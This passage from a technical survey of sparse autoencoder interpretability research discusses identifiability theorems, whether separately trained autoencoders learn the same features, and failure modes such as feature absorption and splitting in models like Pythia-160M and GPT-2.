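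### A condition on the combinations that occur

The restricted isometry property would rule out these ambiguities but is impractical to check. Nelson and colleagues relax it to an approximate restricted isometry property, which covers only the combinations of features that the SAE uses. Draw two inputs independently and let S be the set of features active in either code. The condition holds at level δ if

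(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with nonzero entries only in S, and for almost every pair of inputs. The pairs matter because two codes for the same vector differ by a code on the union of their supports.

To measure this, they average (λᵢ − 1)² over the eigenvalues λᵢ of the matrix of inner products between the columns in S. The eigenvalues all equal 1 if the columns are perpendicular. In practice, S contains the columns for the 2k features with the largest encoder values on a single input, and these columns tend to overlap strongly. The measure can also serve as a penalty during training.

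For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the expected score is 79/768, or about 0.10. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored 0.183, and the penalty reduced the score of SAEs with signed codes from 0.183 to 0.114. With the penalty, then, the directions that compete for the same input overlapped only slightly more than random ones would.

However, a low average doesn't establish the condition. If the 80 columns were linearly dependent, one eigenvalue would be zero and uniqueness could fail, but that eigenvalue would add only 0.0125 (1/80) to the measure.

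### The near-identifiability theorem

Nelson and colleagues then consider two SAEs trained on unlimited data from the same distribution. Their theorem makes these main assumptions about both:

- The approximate restricted isometry property holds with δ below 1.
- For every feature, two supports occur that have only that feature in common.
- Each support occurs with varied strengths, so that its codes fill out some region of k-dimensional space.
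- The vectors have bounded length, and the reconstruction error is below a small threshold ε on every input.

The conclusion is that the two dictionaries and their codes match up to order and sign, with errors that shrink in proportion to ε.

The proof uses the same approach as Hillar and Sommer's. For each support in the first SAE, there are k varied inputs with that support that also share a support in the second. Since both SAEs reconstruct these inputs well, the two supports must span nearly the same subspace. If two supports in the first SAE share only feature i, the corresponding supports in the second share exactly one feature, which is the match for i.

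The original proof had a gap at the first step. Nelson and colleagues found it after the paper's acceptance, while translating the argument into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. They had assumed enough variety among inputs that share a support in the first SAE, but the proof needed it among inputs that share a support in both SAEs. A stronger assumption about variety closed the gap. Lean has checked the matching argument and the error bounds, but not the step that derives the required variety from the new assumption, which has only a written proof.

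The second assumption fails if one feature never occurs without another, as with "dog" and "animal". But it applies to the features the SAEs learned, not to the true ones, so two SAEs that both learned "animals other than dogs" in place of "animal" might satisfy it and agree with each other. Nelson and colleagues therefore claim only that runs agree, not that they recover the true features. The proof would also cover recovery of the true features if the true dictionary and codes met every assumption too, with the same number of features and the same k as the SAEs.

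The threshold on the error is very strict:

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

The number ζ measures how varied the codes on each support are. For vectors of length one and perpendicular columns (δ = 0), ζ is at most about 1. With k = 40, the theorem then applies only if the error is below 0.7% of the vector's length. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, δ is typically about 0.75, which lowers the limit to about 0.1% if ζ is still 1. The SAEs trained on Pythia-160M had typical errors of around 40%, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

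### Four designs on synthetic and real activations

Nelson and colleagues compared four designs, each adding one change to the last. They started with TopK, then allowed signed codes by keeping the 40 coefficients with the largest absolute values. Next they added the isometry penalty, and finally a multistep encoder. This encoder starts from z = 0 and applies

z ← TopK(Sz + W(x − b))

five times, choosing the largest coefficients by absolute value. W and S are learned matrices, and b is a learned offset. The term Sz lets each step correct for overlaps between the features found so far, which a single step can't do.

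Every SAE had 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions and k = 40. One synthetic dataset used directions drawn independently at random ("i.i.d."), and the other used directions drawn from clusters ("mixture"). The real activations came from layer 12 of Pythia-160M and from the image model DINOv2. In the table, dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine similarity between matched directions from different runs. Code overlap is the number of features active in both of two matched codes, divided by the number active in at least one. The last column shows results with a greedy sparse solver in place of the trained encoder.

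| Data | Design | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap, encoder | Code overlap, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| i.i.d. | Signed codes | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| i.i.d. | + isometry penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| i.i.d. | + multistep encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Mixture | TopK | 0.357 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.250 |
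| Mixture | Signed codes | 0.303 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 |
| Mixture | + isometry penalty | 0.319 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 |
| Mixture | + multistep encoder | 0.040 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia-160M | Signed codes | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | + isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M | + multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
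| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| DINOv2 | Signed codes | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| DINOv2 | + isometry penalty | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
| DINOv2 | + multistep encoder | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

With the full design, separate runs on the i.i.d. data produced almost identical dictionaries. Signed codes raised dictionary similarity from 0.606 to 0.935, and the multistep encoder increased it to 0.999. The isometry penalty helped on the clustered directions but made no difference on the i.i.d. data, presumably because random directions are already well spread out.

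The first of these gains is weak evidence about real networks. The synthetic features had positive and negative strengths equally often, so a TopK SAE would have needed 8,192 nonnegative directions to represent them and had only 4,096. On both real models, signed codes slightly increased the error. Real features may therefore be less symmetric than the synthetic ones. However, Nelson and colleagues note that earlier work found lower errors with signed codes, and they suggest that differences in training could explain the conflict.

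On Pythia-160M, signed codes alone gave the best agreement, with a dictionary similarity of 0.873. The full design had the lowest reconstruction error but scored 0.797, below plain TopK's 0.813. The pattern was the same on DINOv2. Better reconstruction went with worse agreement here, whereas on synthetic data the two had improved together.

This doesn't contradict the near-identifiability theorem, because none of these SAEs meets its error threshold. Even the full design on i.i.d. data has a typical error of about 3% of the vector's length, above the most generous limit of 0.7%. The theorem's conditions are therefore stricter than necessary on synthetic data, and they give no prediction for real activations.

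Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to optimisation, since the multistep encoder is clearly expressive enough to lower the error. They also acknowledge that 4,096 directions may be too few. It is also possible that no single sparse dictionary of this size describes the activations, and that many different ones fit about equally well. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Better training should reduce the error and bring the runs together if optimisation is the cause, but if many dictionaries fit equally well, the runs could go on disagreeing however well each one is trained.

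The greedy solver made codes agree more between runs on synthetic data, but on real activations its codes agreed less than the trained encoder's in all eight comparisons. This may be because a simple encoder restricts every run to similar codes, whether or not those codes are the best ones. If so, high code overlap between SAEs partly reflects their shared encoder design.

Greater agreement didn't make the SAEs more useful either. The variant with only signed codes came last on three of four standard tests with Pythia-160M, including how well the language model performed with reconstructed activations. The full design came first on that test, even though its features were the least consistent.

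## Do separately trained sparse autoencoders find the same features?

The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had an average dictionary similarity of 0.80 to 0.87 between runs, depending on the design. Other results range from 3% of features recurring to an average similarity of 0.93. The results vary partly because researchers measure agreement differently, and partly because agreement depends heavily on how the SAEs are trained.

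### Pairing two dictionaries

Because the order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, a comparison starts by pairing them. For two dictionaries D and D′, each with m directions of length one, the usual choice is the one-to-one pairing π that maximises the total cosine similarity

d₁ᵀd′_π(1) + … + dₘᵀd′_π(m)

The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility. Taking the closest pair first can give a worse result. Suppose one dictionary has directions at 40 and 100 degrees in a plane, and the other has directions at 0 and 60 degrees. The closest pair is 40 and 60, with a cosine of 0.94, but choosing it leaves 100 paired with 0, with a cosine of −0.17. The Hungarian algorithm pairs 40 with 0 and 100 with 60, each with a cosine of 0.77.

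Some researchers match each direction with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several directions share a neighbour. This makes little difference for large SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found a 98% overlap between the sets of features matched by the two methods.

Researchers then summarise the m cosines by their average or by the share above a threshold, usually 0.7. If half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and half 0.3, the average is 0.65 and the share is 50%. If every pair has a cosine of 0.65, the average is the same but the share is zero. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so "matching" directions can still differ considerably, but in hundreds of dimensions unrelated directions almost never come that close.

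### Same data, different starting weights

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of Pythia-160M's sixth MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired features between runs twice, once using the dictionaries and once using the encoder matrices. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

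Only 42% of the features passed this test. For an SAE with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3.1 8B, 30% passed. Most pairs were either close matches or nearly unrelated.

Some features remained unmatched even when Paulo and Belrose trained more SAEs. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical run's features appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some features recur reliably and others hardly ever do. The share of features found in only one run fell slowly as runs were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

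Agreement fell when the SAE had more features or a larger k, and rose with longer training. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a stronger effect of k. They trained three TopK SAEs at each value of k on Pythia-70M, with 8,192 features in 512 dimensions, and called a feature stable if both other runs contained a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. The stable share was 64% for k = 64, 56% for k = 128 and 3.4% for k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of the features never activated, and only about 16% of those that did were stable. The spark condition allows k to be at most 256 in 512 dimensions.

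Longer training gives separately trained SAEs more features in common, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 for 10 million to 10 billion tokens and measured the share of features that recurred in at most 5% of other runs. This share fell at first but levelled off at about 8%.

In all three studies, every run used the same data order. Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes features easier to match, so runs that also differed in data order might agree less.

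### Features that recur and features that do not

Many of the unmatched features look meaningful. Paulo and Belrose scored automatic descriptions of the features on a test where guessing scores 0.5. Descriptions of features that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many for features found in only one run also scored well. The description of one feature, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865, although the feature's partner in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and a quite different description. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might never have found this feature.

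Rare features tended to recur least across runs. But frequency alone predicts recurrence poorly. Paulo and Belrose also found many unmatched features that were active more often than features present in every run.

Lim and colleagues found a better predictor in the dictionary itself: directions with close neighbours there were more likely to recur. They had expected isolated directions to recur most, since a crowded region seems to offer more ways to place directions. By combining neighbour closeness with five other statistics from a single run, they could rank a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time.

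Some matches could be false, because a direction in a crowded region is more likely to have a feature from another run nearby. To check, Lim and colleagues compared when matched features were active. The median correlation between matched features' coefficients was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-closest candidate. Most matched features therefore respond to the same tokens and point in similar directions.

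Some features may fail to recur because the data determines the subspace they span but not the individual directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues offer this explanation after training 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. In a typical run, about 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The directions that didn't recur individually still spanned much the same subspace in every run.

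A synthetic test showed that this mechanism can work. Of 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 had random directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a typical feature in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of the other runs. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. The shared subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full 768, so subspaces from different runs would overlap substantially even by chance.

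### An argument that TopK SAEs should agree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue more optimistically in *Position* that well-chosen SAEs can agree closely, and that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs. Their theoretical argument uses Hillar and Sommer's theorem, under which exact k-sparse reconstructions of sufficiently varied data must share a dictionary. A TopK SAE produces k-sparse codes by design, and training pushes its reconstruction error towards zero.

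The dictionary must also satisfy the spark condition. Song and colleagues derive this from a round-trip property, which requires the encoder to recover any k-sparse code z from the vector Dz that the decoder produces. If Dz = Dz′ for two k-sparse codes z and z′, the encoder receives the same vector in both cases and can return only one code, so z and z′ must be equal.

But O'Neill and colleagues' result on one-step encoders rules out the round-trip property for overcomplete dictionaries when k is at least 2. An ordinary TopK SAE therefore can't reach the ideal that the argument describes, and how close it comes has to be measured.

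Song and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They gave the TopK SAE the correct number of features and k. After pairing, its directions had an average absolute cosine of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE, which uses ReLU and a penalty on the sum of coefficients. The standard SAE's score is close to chance, since by a rough calculation two unrelated sets of 16 random directions in 8 dimensions would score about 0.6.

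The test also had 50,000 vectors for 560 possible supports, or about 89 for each, far more than the four randomly drawn vectors per support that are enough in theory. No real dataset comes close to that many per support. For example, Song and colleagues' main TopK SAE for a language model had 16,384 features and k = 20, which allows about 10⁶⁶ supports, but they trained it on 500 million tokens.

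### When the dictionary has the wrong size

In the first synthetic test, agreement between runs rose along with recovery of the true features and reached a similar final value. Song and colleagues therefore propose using agreement as a proxy for recovery when the true features are unknown. Their other tests show that the two can come apart when the dictionary is too large or too small:

| True features | SAE features | Similarity to true features | Similarity between runs |
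|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 160 directions for 80 features, each run found nearly all the true directions, but the runs used their surplus directions differently. The recovery score counts only the best one-to-one matches for the 80 true features, while the agreement score averages over all 160 directions, so agreement can be low even when recovery is good.

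With only 80 directions, no SAE could represent all 800 features, and different runs learned different dictionaries. The 0.75 also overstates how well they did, because close matches are easier to find among 800 candidates, especially in a space with few dimensions.

In natural data, some features are much more common than others. Song and colleagues simulated this with groups of true features that occurred at very different frequencies. The SAE used a disproportionate share of its directions for the common groups and recovered them best. A single SAE can therefore have too many directions for common features and too few for rare ones.

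### High agreement on Pythia-160M

Song and colleagues then trained seven SAE designs on Pythia-160M, using activations from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. Features from TopK SAEs matched best, with an average similarity of about 0.82 across three runs. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, their average similarity was 0.79.

On Pythia-160M, agreement depended strongly on how often features were active:

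| Activations per million tokens | Feature pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,000 | 33 | 0.964 |

One likely reason is that rare features have few training examples. A feature active once per million tokens occurs only about 500 times in a training set of 500 million tokens. The way Song and colleagues measure frequency may also exaggerate the trend, because they use the lower of the two frequencies in each pair, and a mismatched pair is more likely to combine a rare feature with a common one.

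Features with similar directions usually had similar meanings too. A language model rated the similarity of the paired features' automatic descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

### Is TopK more or less stable?

Paulo and Belrose reached the opposite conclusion about TopK, finding that on GPT-2, SAEs with a penalty on the sum of coefficients were more consistent between runs than TopK SAEs. In Song and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, standard SAEs with this kind of penalty scored only 0.47. Song and colleagues attribute the 30% figure to standard SAEs, although Paulo and Belrose obtained it with TopK.

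The choice of measure explains part of the conflict. An average over all pairs includes features that never activate, so the training data no longer changes their directions. Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many of these features, which lowered the average.

But the measure can't explain why the two groups' TopK SAEs differed so much. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs on Pythia-160M, the average similarity was 0.72 among features whose encoder and dictionary pairings agreed, and 0.33 among the rest. The overall average must have been below 0.72, compared with 0.82 for Song and colleagues. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had twice as many features, which tends to lower agreement. They were also trained on MLP outputs instead of the residual stream, a choice whose effect varied between models.

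Agreement also depends on tuning. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each design and reported the one with the highest agreement. The best k for TopK was 20, the smallest value they tried. The best penalty for the standard SAE on Pythia-160M was the largest they tried, so an even larger one might have improved its score.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison, with the same layer of GPT-2 and the same number of features for every design:

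| Design | Average active features | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with a penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These results support Paulo and Belrose's ranking. With about the same number of active features, the penalty gave much better agreement but worse reconstruction. When reconstruction was nearly equal (the middle two rows), the penalty still gave better agreement but used almost three times as many active features. Song and colleagues found the reverse on other models with different training, so neither design is more stable in general.

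### Archetypal SAEs

Researchers can also raise agreement by restricting which dictionaries an SAE is allowed to learn. In archetypal SAEs, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, developed for image models, each feature direction has to be close to a weighted average of real activation vectors. Averaging over every vector would be impractical, so they first summarise the data as 32,000 cluster centres c₁, …, c_N. Each direction then has the form

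dⱼ = wⱼ₁c₁ + … + wⱼ_N c_N + rⱼ

The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, and rⱼ is a small correction. Training adjusts the weights and the corrections but leaves the centres fixed.

On the image model DINOv2, the average similarity between runs was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Reconstruction was almost as good, with 89.3% of the variance explained, compared with 89.5% for the TopK SAE.

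However, the restriction can exclude the true directions. Suppose they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both features are active in every vector with strengths between 1 and 2. In any average of such vectors, the second entry is at least half the first. Without the correction term, the closest available direction to (1, 0) is therefore (2, 1), about 27 degrees away. The learned dictionary on DINOv2 also had a coherence of 0.973, compared with 0.728 for TopK, so at least two of its directions were almost identical.

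Some of the agreement may also come from a shared starting point. In Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres would start with the same dictionary even if their random seeds differ.

Some evidence suggests that archetypal SAEs also recover real structure better. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and tested whether a single SAE feature could indicate if a given object was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE averaged 94% accuracy and the TopK SAE 81%. Each set contained between 9 and 20 objects, so if all were equally common, always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%. The TopK SAE was therefore not far above guessing on this test.

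### Ordered SAEs

In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) aim to fix the order of the features as well as their directions. Their ordered SAE reconstructs each vector from only the first ℓ features in its dictionary, and training minimises the average error over many values of ℓ. This favours dictionaries that put the most useful features first.

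They state a theorem that, under the spark condition and with nonnegative codes, the best dictionary for this loss is the true one, ordered by frequency, but the theorem is false as stated. Suppose two true directions are 30 degrees apart, and each data vector is one of them at strength one, equally often. Let k = 1, and give equal weight to reconstructions from the first feature alone and from both. The true dictionary has no error with both features but an average squared error of 0.5 with only the first, because half the vectors then have no active feature, so its loss is 0.25. If the dictionary's first direction instead lies midway between the two true ones and encodes every vector, the error is 0.067 in both cases. The loss is therefore lower for a dictionary that merges the two features.

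Ordered SAEs still did better than ordinary TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, where some features were much more common than others. Their average similarity to the true directions was 0.814, compared with 0.479 for TopK SAEs. Their similarity between runs was 0.664, compared with 0.572.

Results on real models were mixed. On Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues compared ordered SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which order a few large groups of features instead of every feature. The first thousand or so of the ordered SAE's 4,096 features agreed better between runs, but the later ones agreed less, and average agreement across all features was lower. Ordered SAEs also require more computation, and their reconstructions were slightly worse.

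### Smaller and pooled dictionaries

Eliminating features that don't recur can also raise agreement. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalized the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The shared portion of working features rose from under 2% to about 35% on the same strict test that Paulo and Belrose used.

However, the penalty also disabled about 90% of the features. At k = 40, the number still working fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a better dictionary size, but they didn't test a smaller SAE without the penalty. Agreement between runs was also unusually low before they added the penalty. Fewer than 10% of directions had a match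 above 0.7 in another run, whereas Lim and colleagues reached 64% on the same layer with half as many features and no such penalty.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Some features became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that less reproducible directions can still help with reconstruction.

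### When agreement is misleading

If separately trained sparse autoencoders each recovered every true feature with a dictionary of the right size, they would find the same features. But finding the same features does not show that they are the true ones, since principal component analysis can return the same wrong directions on every run.

SAEs can also agree only because they started from the same weights. When Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs from the same starting weights on two different text collections, the average similarity was about 0.8, well above the result with different starting weights. They suspect the later features hardly changed during training. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all used one random seed. They think an earlier study's success in matching features between neighbouring layers in this collection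 probably depended on the shared seed.

Separate runs can also make the same mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' synthetic test, the ordinary TopK SAEs were more similar to each other (0.572) than to the true dictionary (0.479). If two runs' estimates of a feature have cosines a and b with the true direction, and their errors are unrelated, the cosine between the estimates is about ab, which is no larger than either a or b. For the ordered SAEs, this predicts an agreement of 0.814², or 0.66, almost exactly what Wang and colleagues measured. For the ordinary SAEs, it predicts only 0.23, so their errors must have been largely shared. Agreement was higher than recovery in this case, although Song and colleagues describe it as a practical lower bound on recovery.

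Agreement between runs still provides information that interpretability scores may not. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few features recurred between runs, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. The features that recur in a trained network therefore reflect something it learned, even if they are not its true features.

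Reproducible features also matter more to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions that left out either reproducible or unstable features. They left out four times as many unstable features because these are active less often, but leaving out the reproducible ones still worsened next-token predictions far more. The experiment tested features in large groups, so it doesn't show whether two matched features play the same causal role in the network.

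## What do sparse autoencoders find when the assumptions fail?

Separate runs all tend to make the same error if it lowers the training loss, so comparing them can't reveal it. Such errors appear when activations violate the assumptions behind the uniqueness theorems, and two features are enough to produce one.

### Two features in a hierarchy

Suppose "animal" has the direction a, and "elephant" adds a perpendicular direction b. Both directions have length one, and each feature has strength one when present. Every elephant is an animal, so b never occurs without a. A token about another animal has the activation vector a, and an elephant token has a + b.

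With the true dictionary, an elephant token has the code (1, 1), so its penalty, the sum of the coefficients, is 2. If we keep a but replace b with (a + b)/√2, the elephant token's code becomes (0, √2) and its penalty falls to about 1.41. Tokens for other animals have a penalty of 1 with either dictionary, and both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly, so the wrong dictionary has the lower loss.

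The condition on diverse supports already fails here, so sparse reconstruction leaves the second direction open. The penalty then picks a wrong answer. If the second direction is (b + ca)/√(1 + c²), with c between 0 and 1, an elephant token costs

(1 − c) + √(1 + c²)

This falls steadily from 2 at c = 0 to 1.41 at c = 1. The true dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, because tilting b even slightly towards a lowers the loss. More data or a new random seed would not change these loss values.

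A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but the wrong dictionary still reduces its reconstruction error. Elephant tokens need one active feature instead of two, which leaves room for another feature.

Each learned feature is easy to interpret. One responds to elephants, and the other responds to animals other than elephants. The second resembles the "animals other than dogs" feature that ICA produced, but it has a different cause.

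### Absorption in trained SAEs

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this failure feature absorption, because the specific feature absorbs the direction of the general one. They proved that it lowers the loss of a simplified SAE. Their proof doesn't fix the lengths of the directions, so the sparsity penalty for an elephant token falls from 2 to 1 rather than to 1.41, but the conclusion is the same. They also showed that a one-step encoder can produce the absorbed codes, since the encoder direction a − b gives 1 for other animals and 0 for elephants.

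Absorption also appeared in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with as many latents as features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE showed absorption in that pair and recovered the other two correctly.

In another version, the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time. Because each feature sometimes occurred by itself, the data determined both directions. The SAE still partially mixed them, and the general feature's coefficient fell from 1 to 0.67 whenever the specific one was active. Since the data were sufficient, this error came from the training and its objective.

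Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in language models using the first letter of a word, because the correct answer is known for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the activation vectors of the words. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples. They then compared each probe with the closest feature in each Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 features, and none of the SAEs matched the probes.

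One SAE for layer 3 had a feature for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. But it stayed off for the word "short", while a feature for variants of "short" came on. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the S feature's similarity. But the "short" feature was also about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

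Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other feature did. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature before setting it to zero. This is good evidence that the model was using the absorbed part to identify the first letter.

They then counted such cases automatically. A word counts as absorbed if it meets three conditions:

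- The probe classifies the word correctly, but all the SAE's features for that letter stay off.
- The feature with the largest effect on the model's answer has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
- That feature's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1 on the model's output scale.

The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ReLU and TopK SAEs they trained on other models. The rate rose with the number of features and with sparsity. The measured rate is probably too low, because the count leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed direction or the general feature is only weakened.

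Feature splitting is a milder problem related to absorption. It occurs when a larger SAE replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE had separate features for words starting with lowercase and uppercase L. An analyst can find both and combine them. Absorption is harder to notice, because an analyst who looks at the examples that most strongly activate the S feature will see no sign that "short" is missing.

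### What an optimal dictionary must satisfy

Chanin and colleagues' proof starts from known true features, whereas Dorrell studies what must be true of any local minimum, regardless of how the data were generated. Dorrell's analysis covers nonnegative codes, unit-length directions and a penalty on the sum of coefficients. It assumes the best possible codes, so it ignores the encoder's limits.

Take a feature i and consider only the tokens on which it is off. For each of these tokens, list the value

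zⱼ / (average of zⱼ) − 1

for every feature j, where the average is over all tokens. The value is −1 when feature j is off. Next, list the cosine similarities between direction i and every direction in the dictionary, and reverse their signs. At a local minimum, this second list must lie in the convex hull of the first lists, meaning that it must be a weighted average of them.

For a single pair of features, the main consequence is

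1 − cos θᵢⱼ ≤ (largest zⱼ while i is off) / (average of zⱼ)

Let i be "animal" and j be "elephant". "Elephant" is never active when "animal" is inactive, so the right-hand side is zero and the two directions would have to be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a feature that is active only when another is, even if the network represents such a feature.

A small change to the dictionary shows why. If we subtract ε times the elephant coefficient from the animal coefficient on every token, and add ε times the animal direction to the elephant direction, the reconstruction stays the same and the sum of coefficients falls by ε times the average elephant coefficient. Rescaling the elephant direction to length one cancels a fraction cos θ of this reduction, where θ is the angle between the two directions, so the loss still falls unless the directions are identical. If "elephant"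 were ever on while "animal" was off, the change would make the animal coefficient negative, which the model doesn't allow.

Many other features pass easily. If feature j has strength one on 5% of tokens and sometimes occurs without feature i, the right-hand side is 20 and the left-hand side is at most 2. Even strongly correlated features can pass. Mutually exclusive features, such as "fish" and "bird", are stable whatever their directions if all of them are off at least half the time.

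Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive features. Splitting replaces an "animal" feature with a separate feature for each kind of animal. Absorption does the same, except that one of the features represents all the animals the others don't cover.

A similar condition limits what an optimal dictionary can leave out. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for dogs but none for labradors. Because labradors never occur while "dog" is off, the "dog" direction must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two are perpendicular in the network. A feature that varies widely while "dog" is off can stay out of the dictionary without distorting it.

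### Opposite pairs and very wide dictionaries

SAEs trained on Gemma 2 often contain features that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens and come in pairs with opposite directions. Dorrell explains these pairs by solving the case of data that vary along a single line. In that case, an optimal dictionary needs at most two features, one for each direction along the line. If more than half the data have the lowest value and the penalty is small, one feature is enough.

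This happens because the SAE has a constant offset. When the sparsity penalty is small, the loss is lowest with the offset at the median, one feature representing the values above it, and an opposite feature representing the values below. A pair of opposite features may therefore represent a single quantity, such as sentiment, split at its median.

The same reasoning applies in more dimensions. If two features with different directions are active on a token, their coefficients add up to more than the length of the vector they produce. A single feature pointing straight at the token would need a coefficient equal only to that length, so the penalty would be smaller. With enough columns, an optimal dictionary therefore uses at most one feature per token. It needs one column for every ray from the offset that contains data, apart from tokens so close to the offset that encoding them would increase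 the penalty more than it reduces the reconstruction error.

Splitting can therefore stop only when each ray has its own feature. If most tokens don't concern animals, the elephant example has two rays, along a and a + b, so the absorbed dictionary is already the final state. Activation vectors from a real model will rarely lie on exactly the same ray, so splitting would continue until the dictionary was close to a lookup table with one entry per token.

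### Testing the conditions on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on a ReLU SAE with 24,576 features, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. About 3,700 features were active on more than 0.5% of the test tokens, which gives 14 million ordered pairs. None violated the condition, and a partial search of groups of up to 100 features found no violations either.

Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to data it had not been trained on, with 22 violating pairs at layer 6, 146 at layer 4, and others on French, German and computer code. For example, one feature responds to foreign expressions such as "résumé" in English text, but in French text it is active so often that some grammatical features are active only when it is.

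Passing this test is weak evidence that an SAE is optimal, because a single token with the narrower feature on and the broader one off can be enough to pass. It is no evidence that the SAE's features are the ones GPT-2 itself represents, because training should remove strict hierarchies from the SAE's dictionary even if GPT-2 represents them.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough SAE would learn the one correct set of features. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its features breaks down into smaller ones). Their main tests used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, all for one layer of GPT-2 Small.

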